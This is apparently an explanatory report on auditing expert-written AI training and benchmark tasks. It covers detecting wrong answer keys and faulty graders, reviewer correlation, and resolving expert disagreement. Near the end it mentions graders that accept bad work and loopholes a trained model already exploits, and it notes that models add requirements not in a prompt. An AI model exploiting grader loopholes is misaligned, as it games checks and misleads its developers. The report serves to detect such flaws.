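People who see the same AI suggestions also give more similar answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label themes in recorded conversations. In the main part of the experiment, a majority of five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions. When workers could see them, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the page displayed them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 28–38%. This added agreement raises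 measured reliability whether or not the suggestions are right. The labels were subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so the effect on experts could be much smaller.

Statisticians can account for shared errors by estimating which reviewers tend to vote together and giving their agreement less weight. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, did this for six AI judges on three sets of texts.

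| Judgment | Weighted vote assuming independent errors | Allowing for shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 61% | 68% |

They also prove that a method assuming judges are independent can have the same error rate no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance.

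This approach suits AI judges better than experts. All six judges could label every item, and the researchers used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per set to fit the method. A vendor with 300 reviewers has 44,850 pairs to consider, and most of those pairs have never reviewed the same task. The approach also can't solve the example with the copied verdicts. Once the vendor counts the two identical reviewers as one, only two independent opinions remain, which is too few to determine who is right.

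The vendor therefore needs some answers from outside the group. It could have a senior expert solve 20 of the tasks on which the careful reviewer disagreed with the other two, which would cost about $6,000 for contract tasks. The careful reviewer would be right about 17 of them, which is enough to overturn the scores. Some disputes will have no single right answer and shouldn't count against anyone. The sample should also include tasks on which all three reviewers agreed, because in this example they are all wrong about 4% of the time.

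## Can statistics and AI models find flawed tasks before training?

Statistics and AI models can find many flawed tasks before training, especially those with wrong answer keys that differ from strong models' answers. They are much worse at finding wrong keys that match the models' answers and graders that accept bad work, because in both cases the models' attempts look like ordinary successes. All the measurements below come from benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer, and none come from private training sets.

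### Four warning signs

Suppose the physicist forgot the spin, so the answer key for the rolling-ball task is 3.7 meters per second, and four models attempt the task eight times each.

| Model's average score on other tasks | Attempts that answer 3.7 (the wrong key) | Attempts that answer 3.1 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6 | 2 |
| 60% | 3 | 5 |
| 85% | 1 | 7 |
| 95% | 0 | 8 |

These results contain three warning signs of a flawed task: the strongest models give the same answer but it differs from the key, weaker models pass more often than stronger ones, and the task's discrimination (the correlation between scores on it and scores on the other tasks) is close to −1. Another check is to show a model the prompt and the key and ask whether the key is right.

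None of these signs proves that a key is wrong. Tufino (2026) compared three AI models with 267 students on physics questions. The models' wrong answers converged on a single option, while the students' were more spread out. Most of the models' failures came from misreading diagrams, so sixty identical answers from one model may be one misreading repeated 60 times. Two of the statistics questions that McGee and colleagues flagged did have wrong keys, but the rest were hard, needed an image or referred to another question.

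### Flagging questions by correlation

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used correlations between questions to flag suspicious ones in nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. If a single ability determines which models pass, and more ability always helps, then passing one question should correlate positively with passing any other. They averaged each question's correlations with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark to reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals for the medical sets.

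In the best case, 84% of the 50 questions were invalid, meaning the question was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong or the grader rejected correct answers. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. In one, models had to calculate the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", so models that used the question's notation were marked wrong.

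One safety benchmark used a prompt in heavy slang to test whether models would write a negative stereotype. The prompt asked for a story character who was a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that failed to recognize that "bird" could mean a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better.

The 84% figure is the highest of nine results, and it doesn't measure how many flawed questions went undetected. It also needs to be compared with the flaw rate of unflagged questions. When the researchers inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, so a random 50 from that benchmark would probably have included about 15 invalid ones.

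The method can't be used on training tasks if a project accepts only those that every current model fails, because the results don't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. The project could add weaker models, but they will usually fail too, unless they happen to make the same mistake as the task's author.

The number of models needed is another obstacle. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations. Even at $1 per attempt, running 70 models once on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $70,000. A developer that has paid for exclusive tasks may also be unwilling to send them to competitors' models, although it can run open models on its own computers. A vendor should also compare contract tasks with each other rather than with physics questions, to avoid flagging tasks merely because they need a different skill.

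### Do stronger models move away from the key?

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a more direct test for the pattern in the rolling-ball table. It models the chance that a model matches the key as

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the chance of matching the key changes with ability. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*. The researchers fitted this curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the curve with *d* at 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often. In the rolling-ball example, a falling curve makes the 32 results hundreds of times more likely than any curve that stays level or rises.

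They applied this to about 19,000 questions and 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key did almost as well, at 91.5%. With only seven models, 71% of the method's top 100 flags were correct, compared with 75% for counting disagreements, so a vendor with only a few models may as well use the simpler count.

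The test flagged 874 questions, and 81% of those had a wrong label or no single right answer. So did 3% of the unflagged questions, or roughly 550, which means the test found a little over half of the flawed questions.

These figures are weaker evidence about expert-written tasks than they look. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, partly from other strong models' judgments, so it may have shared the errors that produced the flags. The only expert-written set was GPQA Diamond. Judging its answer keys takes specialist knowledge, and the researchers assumed they were all correct.

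### Asking a model to check the key

The largest recent test of an AI auditor on medical questions is in *From Small to Large*, the November 2026 study that found 107 questions that all twelve models missed. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys for those questions, for 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and for 60 chosen at random from those that every model had answered correctly. The researchers shuffled the 612 questions and hid the other models' answers. Opus answered each question before rating its key. It flagged 136 keys, and a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each one. The reviewer also rejected 125 of these keys, and only those flags stood.

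| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally defensible | Question ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement among models was a useful sign of a flawed question. On 94 of the 107 unsolved questions, at least eight models had chosen the same answer, and it differed from the key. The flag was upheld for 59 of them, and in 45 cases the second reviewer's answer matched the models' answer.

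Only a fifth of the 125 flags concerned a wrong or outdated key. Most were for ambiguity or a second good answer, and a specialist is more likely to disagree with the auditor on those. Clinicians had not yet reviewed any of the flags. The second reviewer's agreement adds little evidence if that reviewer learned medicine from the same texts as the auditor. The lack of flags on the 60 solved questions could mean that their keys are right or that Opus makes the same mistakes as the other models.

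In a smaller test, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and they report that it identified invalid ones with 98% precision. But about 28 of the 30 or so invalid questions had grader faults like the one with "$7.00", and noticing that two answers are the same number is much easier than noticing that a specialist is wrong.

### When the experts accept the correction

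The evidence is most convincing when a task's author rechecks the work and agrees with the model. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

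These specialists had chosen problems from their own research, often by adapting a calculation they had already published, and they still made mistakes that nobody noticed until a model's answer differed from theirs. The audit by Ansari and colleagues found the same thing in other physics benchmarks. A disagreement with a model this strong is now a good reason to recheck a calculation, but not to change the answer key automatically, because Astra also reported errors that weren't there. Without web search, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

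An automated analysis of the answers later found two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues changed the grading to accept the conventions they had seen models use. That is fair for a benchmark, but for a training task it would be better to fix the prompt, because a later attempt may use a convention that nobody has listed.

A simple way to check a rubric is to score the expert's own finished work with it. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports such scores for 33 of them. Most of the manuscripts got full marks on the criteria that applied to them, but at least two failed a mandatory criterion, and one published paper scored 50%. A report supplied with that task scored 92%, so the paper may not have been written to answer the prompt. When an expert's own work does poorly on the rubric, someone should find out why.

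Testing a rubric on work of known quality is safer than asking a model what the rubric lacks, because models tend to add requirements that aren't in the prompt, as the experiments on security reports showed.

### Keys that models happen to match

Many audits save money by examining only the tasks that a model failed. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes a large example. The developers started with 69,168 questions from 15 Arabic benchmark sets and selected those that at least one strong model had missed. Three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then reviewed each selected question separately, and the developers removed a question only if all three found a serious problem. They removed 3,634 questions, or 5.3% of the original set. About half of the problems were in the answer key.

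In one question, two people eat four apples a day between them, but the solution counts five and arrives at 150 instead of 120. Another asks how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The answer key, 130, was right for the 26 letters of the original English version, but a reader of the Arabic translation would use 28 letters and answer 140.

According to the report, the audit can't detect a defect in a question that all the selected models "solve". The audit's 5.3% figure is therefore a minimum, and requiring all three reviewers to agree lowers the figure further. The CMT-Benchmark results showed that such an audit can miss many flaws.

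The most dangerous undetected errors in answer keys are those that the model being trained sometimes matches, because training reinforces the matching attempts. An AI auditor from the same model family may well approve these keys because it is prone to the same mistakes.

An auditor can also have learned the errors directly from its training data. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, one reward model, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers had trained it on 40 million comparisons from public data, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. A developer should avoid an auditor trained on the same vendor's earlier tasks, use another company's model where secrecy allows, and have the auditor answer each task before it sees the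 answer key.

### Audits have bugs too

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe what went wrong when they audited five safety benchmarks. They edited the questions and checked whether scores changed only when the meaning did. In two of the benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the program that scored the answers. An earlier check had suggested that almost all the edits were working, but it had looked at a different program.

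Another program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. In an audit of training tasks, the same bug would make more than half the batch look suspicious. While fixing the missing edits, the researchers introduced a new bug that made some edits appear to have an effect of exactly zero. They noticed it only because they inspected the raw output after a rerun.

This is a small case study of two models, and it doesn't show how common such bugs are. But none would have been visible in the final figures. Before trusting an audit, a vendor should add tasks with known flaws to the batch, confirm that the software flags them, and read a few of the raw answers.

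### An order of checks for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a vendor delivers 1,000 short-answer science tasks, of which 200 are flawed. An expert usually takes an hour to decide whether a flagged task is flawed, but 15 minutes for a grader fault and half an hour when comparing an existing attempt with the author's solution. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the experts are always right.

| Check | New flags | Flawed tasks found | Expert hours | Flawed tasks left | Needs attempts by the model being trained? |
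|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run known good and bad answers through each grader | 30 | 25 | 8 | 175 | No |
| Have three other companies' models answer without the key | 150 | 90 | 150 | 85 | No |
| Have an AI auditor judge each remaining prompt and key | 60 | 24 | 60 | 61 | No |
| Run 16 attempts per task and read the suspicious ones | 50 | 15 | 25 | 46 | Yes |
| Have experts blind-solve 60 random unflagged tasks | – | 4 | 60 | 42 | No |

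The counts are invented, but the 60% success rate for flags from other companies' models is close to the 63% in the medical audit. The checks take 303 expert hours, or about $30,000 at $100 an hour. Blind-solving all 1,000 tasks would take 1,000 hours and would leave 40 flaws if it caught 80% of them. The model runs cost extra. At the prices in *TheoPhysEval*, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about $9 per problem, or $9,000 for the batch. The 16 attempts per task use about as much computing as one training pass with DeepSeek's method.

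The graders should be tested first, because a broken grader makes every later pass rate meaningless. The answers used to test them should include the correct answer in several formats and a few plausible wrong answers. The AI auditor should not see how the other models answered, or it may just repeat their conclusion.

The trained model attempts the tasks late in the process because its pass rates depend on the keys. If an expert corrects only a key, the developer can regrade the saved attempts, but a change to the prompt requires new ones. Any repaired task should go through the first two checks again, since repairs can introduce flaws.

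Finding four flawed tasks in the random sample of 60 suggests that about 7% of the 710 unflagged tasks are flawed, but the number could plausibly be from 13 to 115. If the other companies' models had caught only 45 flawed tasks instead of 90, the expected number in the sample would be about seven. The kind of flaw matters as much as the count, because if all four prompts leave out the same convention, for example, the vendor can search the rest of the batch for that omission.

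Contract tasks with rubrics need a different second check, because they have no single answer for the models to agree on. The vendor can score the author's own memo, a good memo by another lawyer and a deliberately bad one. If settling each flag other than the grader faults takes three times as long, the whole process takes about 900 expert hours, compared with 3,000 for blind-solving every task.

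A vendor can do all of this without the developer's help, except collect attempts from the model being trained. Only those attempts show which wrong answer keys the model sometimes matches, which correct answers the grader rejects because of how the model writes them, and which loopholes the model already uses. Reviewers should read some high-scoring attempts as well as the failures, to catch graders that accept bad work. The developer also needs to repeat this check during training, to catch loopholes too rare to appear in the first 16 attempts.

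## What should be done when qualified experts disagree?

A vendor should find out why experts disagree before deciding whose answer to accept. If one expert made a mistake, a colleague can usually point it out, and if the prompt is unclear, its author can rewrite it. The vendor has to choose between dropping the task and changing what it rewards only when the field has no settled answer. The evidence below comes from benchmarks and from studies of medical images and records, not from private training sets.

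### Three disagreements that look alike

Suppose two experts check a task, and one accepts the answer key while the other rejects it. The vendor's records show one vote each way, regardless of why they disagreed.

One expert may simply be wrong. A radiologist can overlook a broken rib on a chest X-ray that a colleague has spotted.

Experts may disagree because the question is unclear. In *An Evaluation of the Accuracy of Point of Care Ultrasound*, a Canadian study, pairs of experts reviewed 55 scans by family doctors and agreed on only 24. In 19 of the 31 disagreements, one expert gave a verdict and the other said the images weren't good enough to judge. The experts' most common complaint was that there were too few images, so more images might have settled many of these cases.

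Experts may also disagree because the field has no settled answer. Suppose two appeals courts have ruled opposite ways on whether a liability cap covers a regulator's fine, and no higher court has decided. Two good lawyers can predict different outcomes without either having misread anything.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from slips and unclear guidelines and which a project can fix, and signal, which is inherent in the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly separates the label a person believes is right from how reliably they express that belief. A single vote per expert can't show whether a disagreement is noise or signal. Asking the same expert twice can help, since someone who changes their answer probably didn't hold a considered position. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*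 (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

### Discussion and a second vote

Letting experts discuss a dispute and vote again is a more informative test. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tried this on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists judged each image, first individually and then after anonymous online discussion within their panel. The table shows how well the two panels agreed with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

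| Finding | Main reason for disagreement | Majority votes before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rib or other fracture | Some readers missed it | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Where to draw the line | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | Where to draw the line | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | What it represents | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | All of these | 0.37 | 0.33 |

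Disagreements caused by mistakes were the easiest to resolve. Once one reader pointed out a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it. In one dispute about an enlarged heart, the lone dissenter measured the heart against the chest and convinced the other two. Disputes about where to set a threshold lasted longer, and Duggan and colleagues recommend defining the threshold more clearly. Some disputes about fluid in the lungs were never resolved.

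The second panel was essential because it revealed disagreements that remained after each panel had reached a consensus. Panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds, but on nodules the two panels agreed with each other slightly less after discussion than before. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, one panel settled on yes and the other on no. A vendor with a single panel would have recorded whichever answer that panel reached as the consensus.

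*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found the same problem with judgments of research. Ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. A different pair had scored the same proposals, and the researchers' preferences matched that pair's 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Among judgments the researchers marked as strongly confident, the match rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance because there were only 65 to 76 comparisons.

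The discussion transcripts partly explain why talking didn't help more. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort the causes of disagreement, which fall roughly into the three kinds.

| Kind of disagreement | Causes in the transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Misread the proposal (17%); didn't know of earlier work (9%) | 26% |
| Unclear question | Confusing text (6%); unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt (5%) | 11% |
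| No settled answer | Different expectations about what would work (23%); different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility (21%) | 44% |
| Other | | 19% |

The grouping is debatable because clearer instructions could have told the researchers how to weigh importance against feasibility. Still, a short discussion can correct a misreading, while two people who expect different results from an experiment may need to run it to settle the disagreement.

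The second vote should offer more options than accept or reject. For *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, people who rechecked disputed claims could mark one as too vague, such as "Ohio is the best state", where "best" is undefined. A vendor could also add the option "more than one answer is defensible". The discussion takes little time for short items. Pairs in the *TASTE* study spent an hour on five sets of proposals, or 12 minutes per set.

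### How often do experts agree?

On judgments of professional work, experts typically agree about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, although studies measure this in different ways.

HealthBench provides the largest sample. *ClinConsensus* reports that it contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of those physicians on whether a response met one of 34 general criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, two physicians answering at random at that rate would still have agreed on 65% of cases.

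Individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13% of cases with no uncertainty. They also split on only 13% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree on whether a response was honest about the uncertainty. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would not resolve most of the disagreement.

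For GDPval, three experts compared each piece of a model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues report 70.8% agreement, but they count it as half agreement when one grader chose a tie and another chose a winner. Graders who picked win, tie or loss at random would score 56% on that measure.

Two legal studies found slightly less agreement. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers compare AI-written legal work, and a lawyer's preference matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) asked two experts whether passages from French court decisions applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. The experts agreed on 66.6% of the 1,015 passages that an AI model had chosen as likely matches (kappa 0.33), and on 98 of 100 passages that the model had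 rejected. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which items a study selects, and a project that keeps only tasks that models fail should probably expect less agreement.

Experts agree much more often when criteria concern facts. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), experts gave the same answer 82.2% of the time to rubric questions about data analysis plans. In *MKA* (2026), whose criteria cover things like computed values and required fields, the figure was 99.8%.

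| Study | What experts judged | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Whether a medical response meets a criterion | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Cases with a unanimous verdict | 77.5% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | Whether a model's work beats a professional's | Three per piece of work | Same choice, with ties counted as half | 70.8% |
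| Yang and colleagues | Which of two pieces of legal work is better | 51 lawyers | Match with the majority of the others | 66.2% |
| Floro and colleagues | Whether a court applied an article | Two legal experts | Same verdict | 66.6% |
| Baig and colleagues | Which research proposal is better | Ten researchers, four per set | Match with another pair, before discussion | 53% |
| *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* | Whether an analysis plan meets a rubric item | Experts, in 1,774 comparisons | Same answer | 82.2% |
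| *MKA* | Whether work meets a factual criterion | Three per criterion | Same verdict | 99.8% |

Scores can also look more or less consistent depending on the measure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between experts' scores on one set of Chinese legal tasks. But two graders' scores can be highly correlated even if one always gives 15 points less than the other. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) measured how close scores were and found that only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

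### What 71% agreement implies

Suppose every question has two possible verdicts, one of them better supported, and each expert independently gives that one with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement *A* is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With GDPval's 71%, *q* is about 82%. If a vendor took each answer key from one such expert, about 18% of the keys would be wrong, and a model that always gave the better-supported answer would pass only 82% of the time.

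| Agreement between two experts | One expert is right | Majority of three is right | Two experts who agree are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| 77.5% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 82% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

These figures are probably too high, because the formula assumes that all questions are equally hard and that experts never share a misconception. If 42% of questions were obvious and two experts tossed a coin on the rest, they would also agree on 71% of questions, but each would be right on only 71%. If both experts made the same mistake on 10% of questions, 71% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 72%. Unequal skill would make the figures too low, but by a smaller amount. For example, one expert who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 73% of the time would also agree on 71% of questions, and their average accuracy is 84%.

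GDPval also allows ties, so the formula fits it only roughly. More fundamentally, the formula assumes that one verdict is always better supported. That may not be true for the lawyer with two conflicting appeals rulings, in which case *q* doesn't measure anything.

### Dropping contested tasks

Dropping disputed tasks takes little work, and it makes sense when the prompt isn't worth repairing or the vendor has plenty of similar tasks. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) cites earlier work that found this "disagreement removal" to be widespread. Zhai and colleagues instead kept the 689 HLE items they couldn't resolve and labeled each with the source of its uncertainty and the expertise needed to settle it.

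Stricter filtering leaves less data. When *TASTE* kept only confident judgments with a score gap of at least two points instead of one, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but the number of pairs from the same prompt fell from 58 to 18.

Dropping the cases that experts disagree on may also make the remaining set unrepresentative. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians judged how urgently each of 667 patients needed care, and they were badly split on 217. These included 37% of the messages that patients had posted on Reddit, compared with 28% of the other cases. Dropping them would shift the benchmark away from the way patients describe their own symptoms.

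The main argument against dropping disputed cases is that models would then train only on settled questions. Clients often hire a lawyer because the answer isn't obvious, and a model trained only on obvious cases may learn that every question has one answer. On the AcuityBench cases where physicians disagreed, 12 models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians' verdicts. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't show that training on settled questions was the cause.

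Keeping a contested answer key teaches the model one author's opinion as fact. Suppose a model attempts the question about the regulator's fine eight times, answering "covered" five times and "not covered" three times. If the author believes the fine is not covered, training makes "not covered" more likely and "covered" less likely. An author with the opposite view would have trained the model the other way. In either case, the model is likely to become more confident than the case law justifies.

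Both arguments can be right, because one is about the question and the other is about the answer key. The author can keep the question and reward a different answer, such as one that says the courts are split, gives the reasoning on each side and suggests wording that avoids the problem. Experts may well agree on those points. In 20 of the hardest AcuityBench cases, GPT-5.4 was given the physicians' verdicts, described what the disagreement was about and chose an answer. An expert physician agreed with its answer in only 10 cases, but rated its description at least 4 out of 5 in all 20.

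### Majority votes and adjudication

A majority vote works best when a right answer exists and experts make unrelated mistakes. It requires at least three reviews per task, and the other reviewers can outvote the one person who noticed something. In the X-ray study, agreement between three-reader panels was higher when a fracture counted as present if any reader saw it (0.75) than when the majority decided (0.64). A reviewer who notices that a prompt doesn't name the state is like the reader who sees the fracture, so one objection should be enough to have the task checked again.

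Adjudication needs a third expert only for disputed tasks, and it works best when that expert can check the facts. The drawback is that the answer key then depends on how strict that one person is. In the French study, the two experts disagreed mainly because one was stricter, and the adjudicator sided with the stricter one in 73.5% of disputes. A more lenient adjudicator might have produced a very different key. The physician who reviewed the 20 hardest AcuityBench cases agreed with the panel's middle verdict in only six. According to *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, projects often adjudicate once and treat the result as final.

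An adjudicator should be able to decline to rule. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist settled disputes between two annotators, and the researchers excluded questions that the specialist couldn't answer either. They also recorded whether each disagreement would have changed a patient's treatment. A vendor with a limited budget could use the same distinction to decide which disputes to send to another expert.

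Adjudicated answer keys can make a model look worse than it is. Floro and colleagues report that two-thirds of their best system's false alarms fell on passages that the experts had disputed, which is only somewhat more than the 56% of passages with a final label of "no" that were disputed. In each false alarm on a disputed passage, one of the two original experts had given the same answer as the system. A vendor should keep the original votes so that it can spot such cases in training.

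### Keeping only the agreed criteria

A rubric lets a vendor keep part of a disputed task. If lawyers agree that a memo must state the liability cap but disagree about whether the client should accept foreign governing law, the author can delete the criterion about governing law and keep the rest. This works well when the dispute concerns a minor point.

The drawback is that experts agree most about facts, so the remaining criteria may leave out judgment, the problem described earlier with vague criteria. The legal study suggests how much this could matter. Yang and colleagues had Claude write answers to 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality, and lawyers either scored them with expert-written rubrics or chose the better of two. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Lawyers chose the answer meant to be better in 66.9% of direct comparisons, but rubric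 scores ranked it higher in only 54.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Direct comparison was also faster, taking 1.9 minutes per pair, while scoring a single answer took 4.7.

The better answers were usually longer, though, and under one assumption, length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. The rubrics may also have measured something other than the qualities Claude had varied.

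Deleting disputed criteria might not remove much disagreement. In HealthBench, the criterion explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the variation depended on the particular response, so two physicians who apply a criterion identically to one answer may disagree on the next. However, HealthBench's 34 shared criteria are very general, and the result may differ for criteria written for a single task.

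### Rewarding several answers

Another option is to accept any defensible answer. AcuityBench's physicians could choose two neighboring levels, such as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now", if both were reasonable. This is best when experts can list the acceptable answers in advance. But it makes guessing easier, since accepting two of four levels raises a random guesser's pass rate from 25% to 50%. The list may also include an answer that an expert reached by misreading the prompt, so the experts should discuss the task before anyone writes the list.

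A more ambitious option is to train on the spread of experts' judgments. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often assume a single correct label and treat genuine differences between people as noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applies the argument to training chatbots. It cites a finding that people disagreed about more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, and that error alone explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. These datasets record which response people like better, which leaves more room for taste than judging whether a physics answer is correct.

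Rewarding each answer by the share of experts who agree with it is the simplest way to use a spread of expert opinion, but it teaches the model the same single answer as a majority vote. Suppose three of five doctors would send a patient to the emergency department now and two would wait a day. Answering "now" earns a reward of 0.6 and "wait" earns 0.4, so the model earns the most by always answering "now".

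To learn the spread, the model has to state it. Suppose it gives a probability *p* that a doctor would say "now", and the grader picks one of the five verdicts at random. The reward is

$$1 - (p - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if that doctor said "now" and 0 otherwise. Answering 60% earns 0.76 on average, while answering 100% earns 0.60, so the model does best by reporting the real division of opinion. This requires several independent expert verdicts on at least some tasks, which is expensive. It also teaches the model to predict doctors, including their shared mistakes, rather than to treat patients.

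Some researchers have trained models on disagreement, but on much simpler tasks. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* describes a 2014 proposal to use annotators' agreement in training, so that a model is penalized less for errors on labels that people often confuse. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full spread of people's labels for small photographs. These classifiers handled unfamiliar images better than those trained on single labels. Neither project used reinforcement learning or expert-written tasks, so it remains unclear whether the benefit would carry over to a contract task written by a lawyer. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same disputed tasks, one with a single author's answer keys and the other with the full spread of experts' answers, and asking new experts to judge the results.
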